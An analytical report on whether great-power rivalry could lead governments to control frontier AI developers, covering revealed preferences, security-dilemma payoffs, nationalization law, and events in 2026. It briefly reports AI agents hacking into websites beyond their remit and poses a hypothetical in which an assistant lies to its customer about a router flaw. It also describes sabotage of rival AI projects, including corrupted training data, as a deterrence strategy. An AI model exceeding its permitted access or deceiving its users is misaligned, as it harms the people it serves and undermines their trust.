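# Whether state security interests would displace consumer preferences as the target of advanced AI

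## What would it mean for a state to replace consumers as the target of advanced AI?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) reaches most people as a commercial product. A few companies, called frontier developers, train AI models that are among the most capable in existence and sell access to households, businesses and governments. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are among the best known. Governments also have their own reasons to want these models. A model that repairs a bank's software can also search a foreign power grid's software for weak points, and a government that fears a rival may care far more about the second use.

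Developers build and train an advanced AI system to satisfy the wants of a person or group, or to serve some purpose. That person, group or purpose is the system's target. One common forecast is that the target will mostly be existing people, with the wants they show when they shop. Rivalry between great powers might make that forecast wrong by putting governments in charge of what the leading systems do. It is hard to judge whether this would happen without defining terms carefully, because a state can restrict an AI system, buy it or use it in a war without changing what the system does for everybody else.

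### Barnett's forecast and his concession

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, set out the forecast in two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. In *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, Barnett (2023) supposed that engineers solve "alignment", the technical problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. He argued that aligned AI would then act roughly like a huge increase in the wealth of the people alive at the time, letting each of them have more of whatever they already wanted.

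He infers what consumers want from what they buy. The chart he uses shows American households spending most of their money on things like housing, utilities and vehicles, and 3.1% on voluntary gifts and charity. He thinks growing richer has not changed this much, since people today are many times wealthier than their ancestors and still look after themselves, their families and their friends first. He gives meat as an example of a selfish want that conflicts with an altruistic one, since many people dislike animal suffering but most of them still eat meat.

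Barnett extends his argument from households to AI through an analogy with hiring. Employers generally want workers who serve the employer's interests, so a worker devoted to humanity at large would get fewer job offers. He expects the same of AI. Developers could build benevolent systems that served everyone, but people would not want to pay for them, so the systems that sell will carry out the wishes of individual buyers, within the law and ordinary moral norms.

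Twelve days later, Barnett (2024), in *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, added the supply-side argument that companies usually cater to their customers, and that a company that does not will lose them to one that does. He also rejected the idea that a single team will build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most of the mental work people do) and give it the team's own values. He expects capability to rise gradually, with the market forces and laws that shaped GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, still shaping its successors. His argument depends heavily on this continuity, because without it we could infer little about later AI from today's software market.

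The household figure needs correcting, though the correction supports Barnett's argument. He said the chart showed the median household, but his source, Engaging Data's *How do Americans Spend Money?*, plots averages for income groups. In the newest edition of the underlying survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026), "cash contributions" were $2,237 out of average spending of $81,905, or 2.7%. Even that overstates altruism, because the survey questionnaire, in the Bureau's *Section 19*, counts child support, alimony and money for students living away from home as contributions, along with gifts to charities. In 2024, households gave an average of $781 to religious organizations and $322 to charities and other organizations, according to the Bureau's *The New Year and household spending* (2026). Together, these gifts were about 1.4% of that year's spending.

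The bureau's table of spending has no entry for income tax, and that omission matters more here than the size of the charity line. The table therefore leaves out whatever households pay through that tax towards armies and intelligence services, and a defender of state control could reply that people want security too but buy it collectively. Whether governments want what their citizens want is a separate dispute. Another objection is that selfish wants might run out as people grow very rich, which would leave most resources for other ends. Barnett thinks it is unclear whether such wants can run out.

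Barnett's forecast includes regulation, so a new AI law does not refute it. He lists three developments that could. Training has large economies of scale, which may leave few firms and weak competition between them. Developers may become rich enough to hold political power. In the extreme case, a government may take over AI development and monopolize it.

Barnett does not find these points strong enough to overturn his view. But the view he is defending is that developers' own values will play a relatively minor part, and his reply fits that question better than it fits the case of the government. A firm that ignores its customers loses them because they can go elsewhere. Under a state monopoly they cannot, so the competition that was supposed to keep AI aimed at consumers is gone. Barnett does not say how likely such a monopoly is or what might cause it. The rest of this report is about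 his concession.

### What purchases reveal, and whose wants they are

Barnett relies on what economists call revealed preferences, which are the preferences people show through what they buy, choose and ask for, as opposed to what they say they value or would value on reflection. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists revealed preferences as one of several things an AI system could follow. The others are a person's literal instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences the person would have if rational and informed, the person's objective interests, and the moral values of an individual or society. These can easily conflict. For example, a smoker's purchases reveal a preference for cigarettes, but smoking is against the smoker's interests.

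Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, objects to using revealed preferences as a guide because people want things that harm them, some want to harm others, and people who have had little learn to want less. These objections concern whether AI ought to serve such preferences, so they don't refute Barnett's claim, which is a prediction about what will happen.

Gabriel also argues, more relevantly here, that behaviour is good evidence only about choices people actually face, so it reveals little about rare situations such as emergencies. Buying a coding assistant shows that someone is willing to pay for code, but not how much slower or more expensive an assistant they would accept in return for better national defences against cyberattack. Markets are least informative about war and sabotage, the subjects on which a security ministry claims to speak for the public.

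Anthropic, which published the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026, gets most of its revenue from businesses that pay for each use of its models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, and that the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue.

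On the whole, these sales support Barnett's premise about competition. According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic's early focus on training its models for coding drew in business customers, which is roughly how a market is supposed to steer research. Customers can also switch providers. PitchBook's investor report *Q2 2026 An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of business spending on language models at 40% and OpenAI's at 27%. Anthropic itself has warned investors that customers could switch to cheaper or open-source models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026).

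A business, however, passes on consumers' wants only indirectly. An insurer that buys a model to process claims wants them handled cheaply and may be glad of a model that finds reasons to refuse them, while the policyholder wants to be paid. The policyholder's preference affects the developer only if enough people leave the insurer over it, and they may not know that a model was involved. Business revenue can also reflect a state's wants, since a software contractor whose main client is a defence ministry is recorded as a business customer. A high share of business revenue is therefore evidence that the developer answers to buyers, but weaker evidence that it answers to the public.

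### How a model comes to have a target

Nobody types a target into a language model. It builds up over several stages, and different people have a hand in each.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the text. The developer has the model predict the next fragment of an enormous body of writing and corrects it slightly each time. The model gains knowledge, language and a good deal of skill this way, along with whatever slant the text had. Axios' *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold* (2024) traces a system's point of view to this data and to the developer's efforts to offset its biases. A model at this stage has no settled habit of serving anyone, and will continue a love letter or a ransom note equally well.

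Post-training is the later stage, in which the developer teaches the general model how to behave, what to refuse and whom to obey. In one standard method people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain the assumption underneath, which comes straight from the economics of revealed preference: the raters' choices reflect a hidden score, or utility, U. The usual model allows for some noise and makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × expected U). For two answers A and B this works out as

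P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [U(A) − U(B)])).

The parameter β measures how consistently people pick what they prefer. If answer A scores one unit higher than answer B and β is 1, raters pick A about 73% of the time. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is very large they almost always pick A. The developer estimates the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable, then trains the model to produce answers that score highly. Code provides a more direct signal because a computer can run the program and check whether it works.

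Gabriel writes that in this kind of training the reward defines the goal, so whoever decides what earns reward is very close to deciding the target. In practice, the resulting U combines the judgements of many raters, who follow guidelines the developer wrote, rather than reflecting any one customer's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this confuses a judgement under one standard, such as helpfulness, with what a person wants all things considered. They would rather have the people affected negotiate standards suited to a system's role, such as that of a good assistant, and align the system with those standards. If developers took that advice, a government could argue for its interests in the negotiation without intervening in training.

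Developers also write down how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution. Developers use these documents in post-training. The documents commonly give the developer's own rules the most authority, followed by the instructions of the business that has built a product on the model, and then those of the person using it.

The instructions given at the time of use come last. They consist of standing instructions from the business and the request that the user types. They change from one conversation to the next and don't alter the trained model. On a podcast with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill described a range from a hammer, which is purely an extension of its owner's will, to an AI with goals wholly its own. He thinks the real debate is about where in between AI should sit. Unless an AI is purely an extension of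 the user's will, someone else has decided part of what it will do. At present that is mostly the developer, but it could be a state.

### Four decisions and three degrees of influence

To judge who is in charge, we can reduce these stages to four decisions: which capabilities get research and compute (the processing power used for training), which behaviour the developer trains into the system, who may use it and for what, and whose instructions take priority when they conflict.

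Suppose a company sells an assistant that writes and repairs code, and its home country's defence ministry wants it for cyber operations, which here means finding flaws in foreign networks and writing programs to exploit them. Customers would like the next round of training to cover banking software and mobile apps, while the ministry would like it to cover the control systems of power stations. The version on sale won't write attack code, and the ministry needs one that will. The company also wants to sell to foreign buyers whom the ministry regards as hostile.

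The conflict over instructions is the most awkward of the four. The ministry might be using a flaw in a common make of router to listen in on a foreign army when a customer at home asks the assistant to check the same router for flaws. The ministry would then want to keep open a flaw that the customer wants found and fixed.

The state can influence each decision to one of three degrees. It can set limits, ruling out some uses while customer preferences determine the choice among the rest. It can take priority, so that it is served before customers. Or it can replace customers, so that the decision serves its aims instead of their preferences.

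| Decision | Limit | Priority | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The state forbids work on self-spreading attack programs. Demand steers the other research. | Power-station work gets compute first. Banking and mobile apps wait for the next round. | The ministry's list sets the training plan. Customer features survive only where they serve it. |
| Trained behaviour | The law requires the assistant to refuse requests for attack code. | The company finishes a ministry version first, then trains one to suit customers. | The company trains the model that everyone uses to the ministry's standard. |
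| Use | The state bars sales to listed foreign buyers. | The ministry gets each model months early and has first call when capacity is short. | Only the state and its contractors may use the leading models, for tasks the state assigns. |
| Instructions | The assistant declines illegal orders and otherwise obeys the customer. | When both need the assistant at once, the ministry's job runs first. | The assistant tells the customer that the router is sound. |

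A state can fall in different columns of the table for different rows. For example, it might have priority over use but no influence over trained behaviour. A state could also gain control gradually through contracts, rules, ownership stakes and security requirements, which some writers call soft nationalization. This could move a developer from left to right across the table without a single transfer of ownership.

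### What would count as replacement

Much of what governments do to AI companies limits them without replacing customers as the target of development, though most of it is reported as a seizure of control. Export bans, compulsory safety tests before release, and rules that keep one supplier's products out of government offices are all limits of this kind. Each may cost the developer a great deal of money, but the developer still builds its next model for its remaining customers.

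Some state uses of AI look like replacement but don't even limit what developers build for consumers. A ministry that pays the market price for a standard product is a customer. A ministry that downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) and retrains it for cyber operations changes the target of its own copy but not of the public version. States also don't cause every departure from customer demand. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns even while it was racing to meet demand. The delay suggests that customers don't settle everything, but without evidence of government pressure, it isn't evidence of state influence.

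The state would have replaced consumers as the target if developers consistently favoured the state where the two want different things. On capabilities, the sign would be that leading developers, through several generations of models, deny compute to work that customers are offering to pay for and put it into work that only a state wants. On behaviour and instructions, the sign would be a general product that works against its buyer's lawful request for the state's benefit, as with the router. A single such case would be replacement on one narrow matter if the product still did what customers asked in every other respect. State security would have displaced consumer preferences as the target of advanced AI only if the pattern held across most of what the leading systems do and across the leading developers together. If only one developer turned to serving the ministry, its customers would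 move to the others through Barnett's mechanism.

A ban on selling the best models to the public is hard to classify. It directly limits only use, since a model the company has already trained keeps its behaviour, but it could also change what the company trains next. Training is expensive. The Indian Express puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, equal to 55% of its revenue. A company that may not sell its best model has to find someone else to pay for the next one, and if the state pays, its priorities are likely to determine what that model is trained to do. The ban becomes control of the target if the developer stops improving what customers would buy and works on what the state wants instead, but it remains a limit on use if the developer continues that work in the expectation of selling it later.

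Bans, contracts and blacklists end up in court files and newspapers, but companies rarely publish how they divide their compute or what they tell their raters. The public record will therefore tend to show limits sooner and more fully than replacement. Some of the better evidence may be indirect, such as the absence of a legal product that many customers want and developers know how to build.

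## Why might rivalry between great powers lead governments to take control of AI?

Matthew Barnett grants that a government monopoly could overturn his forecast, but he gives no reason why a government would want one. Writers on national security have supplied a reason, and their argument goes roughly like this:

- Advanced AI could decide the military balance between great powers.
- A rival power may get it first.
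- Private companies cannot protect it from that rival, or will not direct it to defence.
- Governments must therefore take charge of its development.

A government that accepts only the claims about military power and the rival has a reason to move quickly, but it can do so by buying from the leading companies. It has a reason to take those companies over only if it also accepts the claim about private companies.

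### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the first full statement of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and improve quickly until they reached superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. He thought superintelligence would give the country that had it a decisive military advantage, and that China could catch up by theft because the leading American companies guarded their secrets badly. He predicted that the US government would start some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. He was partly forecasting what officials would do once they understood the stakes and partly advising them to do it.

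Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the idea and made the pursuit of AGI the top recommendation in its annual report (The Washington Times, 2024). It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (MeriTalk). The Manhattan Project was the secret American project that built the first atomic bomb.

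The commission mostly defended the claim about the rival, but its evidence was weak. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes it as calling the two countries "neck and neck", but that sentence describes critical and emerging technologies as a group, with the lead varying among them, and doesn't show that China was close to AGI. Despite the project's wartime name, the commission also wasn't asking the government to seize AI companies. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with them. Such a programme could give the state priority over other customers while the companies kept their owners and other business.

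The most detailed defence of the military claim is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They describe two levels of advantage. A state might acquire something like a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a rival's critical infrastructure, which would let it subdue other countries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. Or it might undo deterrence itself, by locating every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher or by intercepting whatever the other side fired. They call this second outcome a strategic monopoly.

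Even a short lead could matter if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a developer builds an AI researcher that works a hundred times faster than a person, and runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A three-month lead would then equal thirty months of progress at the old pace.

Hendrycks and his co-authors don't put a probability on any of these possibilities. Better technology has also often failed to win wars. The United States had far superior weapons in Afghanistan and still left in 2021, with the Taliban back in power. That example is less relevant to a threat against a country's nuclear forces, because the country's survival would be at stake. Governments may take control of AI even if the fear is exaggerated, because they act on what they believe about a rival.

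### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when a state's effort to defend itself makes its rival less safe. The rival responds in kind, and both end up worse off than if neither had acted. An example with invented numbers shows how this could lead to state control of AI.

Two rival states each have private developers that sell AI to the public. Each government can leave its developers alone or take control of them and turn them to military work. If both governments leave their developers alone, each state gets a payoff of 10. A state that takes control loses 3 from lost sales and slower growth. If only one state does it, that state also gains 1 from its military lead, while the other loses 7 because it is exposed. If both do it, neither has a military lead, and each loses another 1 from the higher risk of war and accidents.

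| | State B leaves developers alone | State B takes control |
|---|---|---|
| State A leaves developers alone | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 3, B gets 8 |
| State A takes control | A gets 8, B gets 3 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

If A is sure that B will leave its developers alone, A should do the same, since 10 is better than 8. If A is sure that B will take control, A should take control as well, since 6 is better than 3. Usually A won't be sure. If A thinks B will take control with probability q, leaving developers alone is worth 10 − 7q to A on average, and taking control is worth 8 − 2q. These are equal when q is 0.4, so A takes control if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that B will, even though both governments would prefer that neither did. B can reason the same way about A, so rumours of a secret programme might be enough to lead both to take control.

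The dilemma is worse if the winner takes everything. Suppose a state that takes control alone gains 6 instead of 1, and so ends up with 13. Taking control is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so reassurance from the rival would not change the state's decision.

In both versions, though, the governments have only two choices. A real government has at least one more, which is to pay private developers for military work while they go on serving their customers. Say that these contracts cost the state 1 instead of 3, and that they provide a share s of the protection that full control would provide. Against a rival that has taken control, the state then gets

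10 − 1 − 1 − 7 × (1 − s) = 8 − 7 × (1 − s),

where the second 1 is again the risk of war and accidents. This beats the 6 from taking control whenever s is above 5/7, or about 71%. So fear of the rival produces an arms race, but it produces a takeover only if the companies fall well short of what the state could do itself. How far short depends on the stakes. If being exposed costs 20 instead of 7, the companies have to provide more than 90% of the protection, and a government that believes its survival is at risk will put up with very little shortfall.

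### Can private companies be trusted with it?

Companies may be unable to protect their models. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that one unknown flaw in Slack, the office messaging program, or in the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Companies have also had trouble containing their own systems. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents, which carry out tasks online without close supervision, hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal.

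It isn't obvious that a takeover would improve on this. A ministry that took over OpenAI would inherit the same models and the same uncertainty about how to control them. It might provide better physical security, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a large fraction of the top researchers in an American state project would be Chinese nationals, so the project would have to choose between talent and secrecy.

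Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say they have seen no credible account of how light regulation of AI companies could stay stable, and they expect governments to get more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. (This is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, not Matthew Barnett.) That prediction seems right to me, but "more involved" could mean anything from safety tests to ownership. They also call for research into how private companies typically develop national security technology, which would help a great deal in estimating how large s is.

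### Deterrence instead of a race

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that AI could decide the military balance, but they reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Satellites would easily spot the facility, and China wouldn't wait for the project to succeed. It would have a reason to disable the project first, because it would be in danger along with everyone else if the Americans lost control of their AI, and at the Americans' mercy if they kept control.

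Their own proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, builds on this. It is modelled on the nuclear standoff, in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Here each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that aims at dominance. States would start with spying, then move to covert interference such as corrupting training data, and then to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missiles would be a late resort. Each state would rely for its safety on being able to stop anyone from finishing the race, rather than on finishing first, and the likely result is a stalemate that delays superintelligence.

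The example above shows why this might work. If B can reliably disable A's project, A loses 3 by taking control and gains nothing, while B stays close to 10 without doing the same. Neither government then has a reason to take control.

The proposal would leave consumers fairly well off. It includes inspections, partly so that states don't attack data centres that only run AI services for the public. Governments would limit the most dangerous research, and customers would still shape the rest. These limits could be hard to enforce, however, because the same chips can be used to run customer services one week and train a new model the next. Rival states would also have as much reason to attack a private company racing towards superintelligence as a ministry doing the same, which gives the company's home government a reason to supervise it closely.

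Barnett and Scher doubt that the standoff would be stable. Developers' security would have to keep terrorists out while still letting rival states see in and interfere, and nobody knows whether that combination would last.

### Would a state project defeat itself?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the belief motivating a race to superintelligence also makes the race dangerous, because if superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage, a rival has every reason to attack the project or start its own. They add that hurrying raises the risk of losing control of the AI, and that a government with such a system could threaten democracy at home. They think the two powers face a trust dilemma, like the one in the table, where each would hold back if it were confident that the other would. Cooperation would then be possible if each could check on the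 other.

A pause in AI development would be hard to verify. Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a voluntary pause because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work. The warning about sabotage applies most strongly to a single, visible project that openly seeks dominance. A government that gained control slowly, through contracts and security rules, would give its rival no obvious moment to strike.

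### Who benefits from talk of a race?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, rejects the common belief that a country has to give up safety oversight to win at AI. He thinks this belief survives because it is useful to the people who spread it. Companies encourage it. OpenAI, for example, warned the US government in a submission of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri argues that the belief depends on three false assumptions, which are that technological leads last, that regulation slows innovation, and that speed makes a country safer. Against the first, he cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

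Self-serving claims can still be true. The shrinking gap suggests that a lead won't last, but it also makes it more plausible that the rival reaches advanced AI first. If AI did start to automate AI research, a lead of a few months could matter much more than it has so far.

Abiri's account is a stronger objection to the claim that rivalry leads to state control. The companies he describes cite competition with China as a reason for the government to stay out, while Aschenbrenner cites it as a reason for the government to step in. So we can't tell from talk of a race which policy will follow. Abiri himself wants stronger regulation, which would limit developers without making them serve the state's aims.

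### Does national power need customers?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, add most to the power of the country that spreads them through its whole economy. That may not be the country that invents them or leads in the most advanced industry. Germany excelled in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine-based production across many industries. Japan later led in consumer electronics and important parts of the chip industry, while American businesses made wider use of computers. Ding largely credits broad engineering education, which supplies the people who adapt a new technology to ordinary work.

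If AI is like this, a government that reserved the best models for its armed forces would weaken its own country, because hospitals, factories and banks have to find uses for AI, pay for them and demand improvements. This is roughly the market that Matthew Barnett describes. If Ding is right, a state in the example loses more by taking control. If it loses more than 6 instead of 3, it does better to leave its developers alone even when its rival has taken control.

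Defenders of state control can reply that Ding's cases unfolded over decades, whereas a weapon that disabled a country's nuclear forces would matter at once. They can add that capable AI might supply much of the engineering skill that Ding thinks schools must provide. That would speed up diffusion, but businesses would still need access to the models. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect successful adoption of AI to be a determining factor in national strength. Governments therefore have good reason to keep customers involved if they expect a long rivalry, but little reason to care about diffusion if they expect a decisive weapon within a year or two.

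### What American and Chinese leaders said in autumn 2026

President Trump has made the winner-takes-all argument. After meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November 2026, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

His administration has nevertheless not concluded that the state must take over. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American AI labs to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent accepts that there is a race but, unlike Aschenbrenner, trusts private companies to win it.

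Trump and Xi also set up a regular dialogue on AI at their September summit in Washington and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported.

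According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua described Xi's position more broadly, reporting that he wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump then announced "joint guardrails" but did not say what they would contain or how they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the military pledge will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

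In a trust dilemma, a working hotline and shared testing methods could help by giving each government less reason to fear a surprise. These agreements don't yet let either side verify what the other is building. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The military pledge covers only how armed forces use AI, so it doesn't limit what developers can build.

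Xi and Trump describe the rivalry differently. In September Xi called for competition to stay within limits, according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that his country opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Frudd reported that Trump later said he was open to reasonable rules if they didn't destroy "trillions of dollars of value", and that he also said the United States was leading in AI "by a lot". Chan thinks this confidence gives Trump more room to negotiate. The country that is behind has its own reasons to ask for restraint, so Xi's words are weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead.

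The US and Chinese governments have kept competing over hardware. The Straits Times reported that on 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. KJZZ reported that Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. These restrictions affect who gets computing power and where companies may put it, but companies still decide what to train.

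The administration may stop trusting American AI companies after a serious accident. Frudd reported that Bessent told CNBC any AI-based attack came from foreign models, which he described as predominantly Chinese. But OpenAI had by then admitted that its own agents had broken into websites. If an American system did much greater damage, officials would find it harder to describe the private labs as the country's best defence.

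## Could a government nationalize the leading AI developers, and what would it then build?

If American officials stopped trusting the private labs, they could take charge of them in several ways. They could seize a company and run it. This is nationalization in the ordinary sense, a transfer of ownership or full operating control to the state. They could also merge the leading developers into one project under state direction, which can redirect research just as thoroughly while the companies stay in private hands. Or they could buy or demand a stake and act as a shareholder, though this may change nothing except who gets the profits.

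### Seizure under American law

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows the government to take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation". Courts usually interpret that as market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets, in that case a pesticide maker's test data. The government would therefore probably owe compensation even if it took only a model's parameters.

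Temporary control can also cost the government money. It took over coal mines during the Second World War to end a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Supreme Court made it compensate the owner of one mine for losses under government control.

Even if the government pays compensation, the president needs legal authority to order a seizure, as the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take possession of most of the country's steel mills to keep weapons production going. The companies sued, and within two months the court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had considered granting such a power in 1947 and declined. The majority held that being commander in chief did not entitle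 the president to take private property to keep factories running.

Later courts have relied heavily on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. A president who seized OpenAI by executive order would need a statute to have a strong legal case, and government lawyers would probably cite the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on government orders to industry.

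*Youngstown* leaves Congress free to nationalize a developer by statute, provided the government pays for it. Congress came close to nationalization in 2008, when it strengthened a regulator's power to take over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Within weeks the regulator took control of both and replaced their chief executives, though private investors still held shares.

The case may also protect an AI company less than it protected the steel companies. Truman had to return the mills, and their owners could carry on as before. Officials who held a developer's data for two months could copy its best models, and a later court order to return them would not undo the copying.

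### Price, people and machines

Anthropic was valued at $965 billion as of June 2026, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in the autumn, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Buying both companies at those valuations would cost nearly $2.4 trillion. Buying Google's AI laboratory would add to the cost, and the government would first have to separate it from the rest of Google.

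Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that nationalization was very unlikely, even though the companies were worth less then than in 2026. He argued that buying them at the market rate would cost trillions, while taking them without paying would meet strong legal and political opposition. He added that technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, and that much of their value rests on hopes for AI, so a government that stopped them from profiting would damage the whole stock market. Anthropic has since spread its ownership further by selling shares to the public. The opinion piece *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (Day, 2026) puts that sale at $81.3 billion and calls it the largest on record.

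The price is this high only while investors are optimistic. Both companies lose money, as TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports, and Day puts Anthropic's spending commitments at about $900 billion. If investors stopped covering the losses, the government could take control cheaply as a rescuer, much as it did with the mortgage companies, but it would also take on the spending commitments. A rescue seems a more likely route to state ownership than a seizure in good times, and it might have little to do with China.

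Employees are harder to take over than shares, because they can resign. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. A state employer would also impose much stricter conditions. Belfield writes that staff at many secure government sites work in cramped, windowless rooms, cannot bring in personal devices, have their finances and private lives vetted, and face restrictions on foreign travel. He expects such conditions to severely hurt recruitment and retention and to slow research.

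A government that seized OpenAI or Anthropic would also lack some of what it needed to train the next model. Both companies rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, and the best chips come mostly from Nvidia, which relies on TSMC to make them in Taiwan using Dutch machines. Belfield thinks this gives America's allies some leverage over a project that shut them out. They could withhold equipment and talent and pool them in their own project, though he calls that a second-best option, partly because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence.

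### Control without ownership

AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke conclude from obstacles like these that the US government will mostly avoid seizing AI developers. They instead expect soft nationalization, in which the government adds controls one at a time as its security concerns grow and takes full ownership only if everything else fails.

Their list of possible controls starts with reporting rules and government liaisons inside the labs. Under stronger controls, officials might approve large training runs, vet customers, sit on company boards or choose executives. Under the strongest, a federal agency might absorb the leading labs or become the sole distributor of advanced AI. Officials could combine these measures to suit the threat, so there may be no clear point at which regulation becomes nationalization.

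Cheng and Katzke distinguish owning frontier AI from controlling it, and argue that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. It cares about cyberattacks, weapons and China's access to AI. It could have a great deal of control over those with little or no ownership, and comparatively little over commercial uses. The state would then limit some uses and take priority in others, while customers continued to shape most of what the companies sell. But some of the harsher measures on their list would go further, such as making the government the sole distributor, which would let it deny most customers access.

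A dispute at Nvidia in November 2026 suggests that a government's influence over a company can depend little on how much of it the government owns. The board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after letting him go, allegedly under intense lobbying from the White House, according to Mint's *Maybe I should do it*. The US government owned no part of Nvidia. It owns about a tenth of Intel, another American chipmaker, but has agreed to vote with the board there on most matters. If the allegation is true, the government had more influence over who ran Nvidia than over who ran Intel.

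The administration has also won changes inside the AI developers without buying shares. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. On 3 December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These commitments cover safety controls, so they limit the companies but don't give them a new customer.

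Critics reply that Cheng and Katzke's forecast treats AI as an ordinary technology. They argue that if officials became convinced superintelligence was close, they would find the money and pass the laws, and the result would be full nationalization or something hard to tell apart from it. Cheng answers that politicians will probably take several years to become that worried, and will try lighter controls in the meantime. How well those controls work would then affect whether politicians go further. This is a reasonable description of how governments usually behave, but they may not have several years if AI begins to speed up its own development, as Leopold Aschenbrenner expects.

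### Designs for a central project

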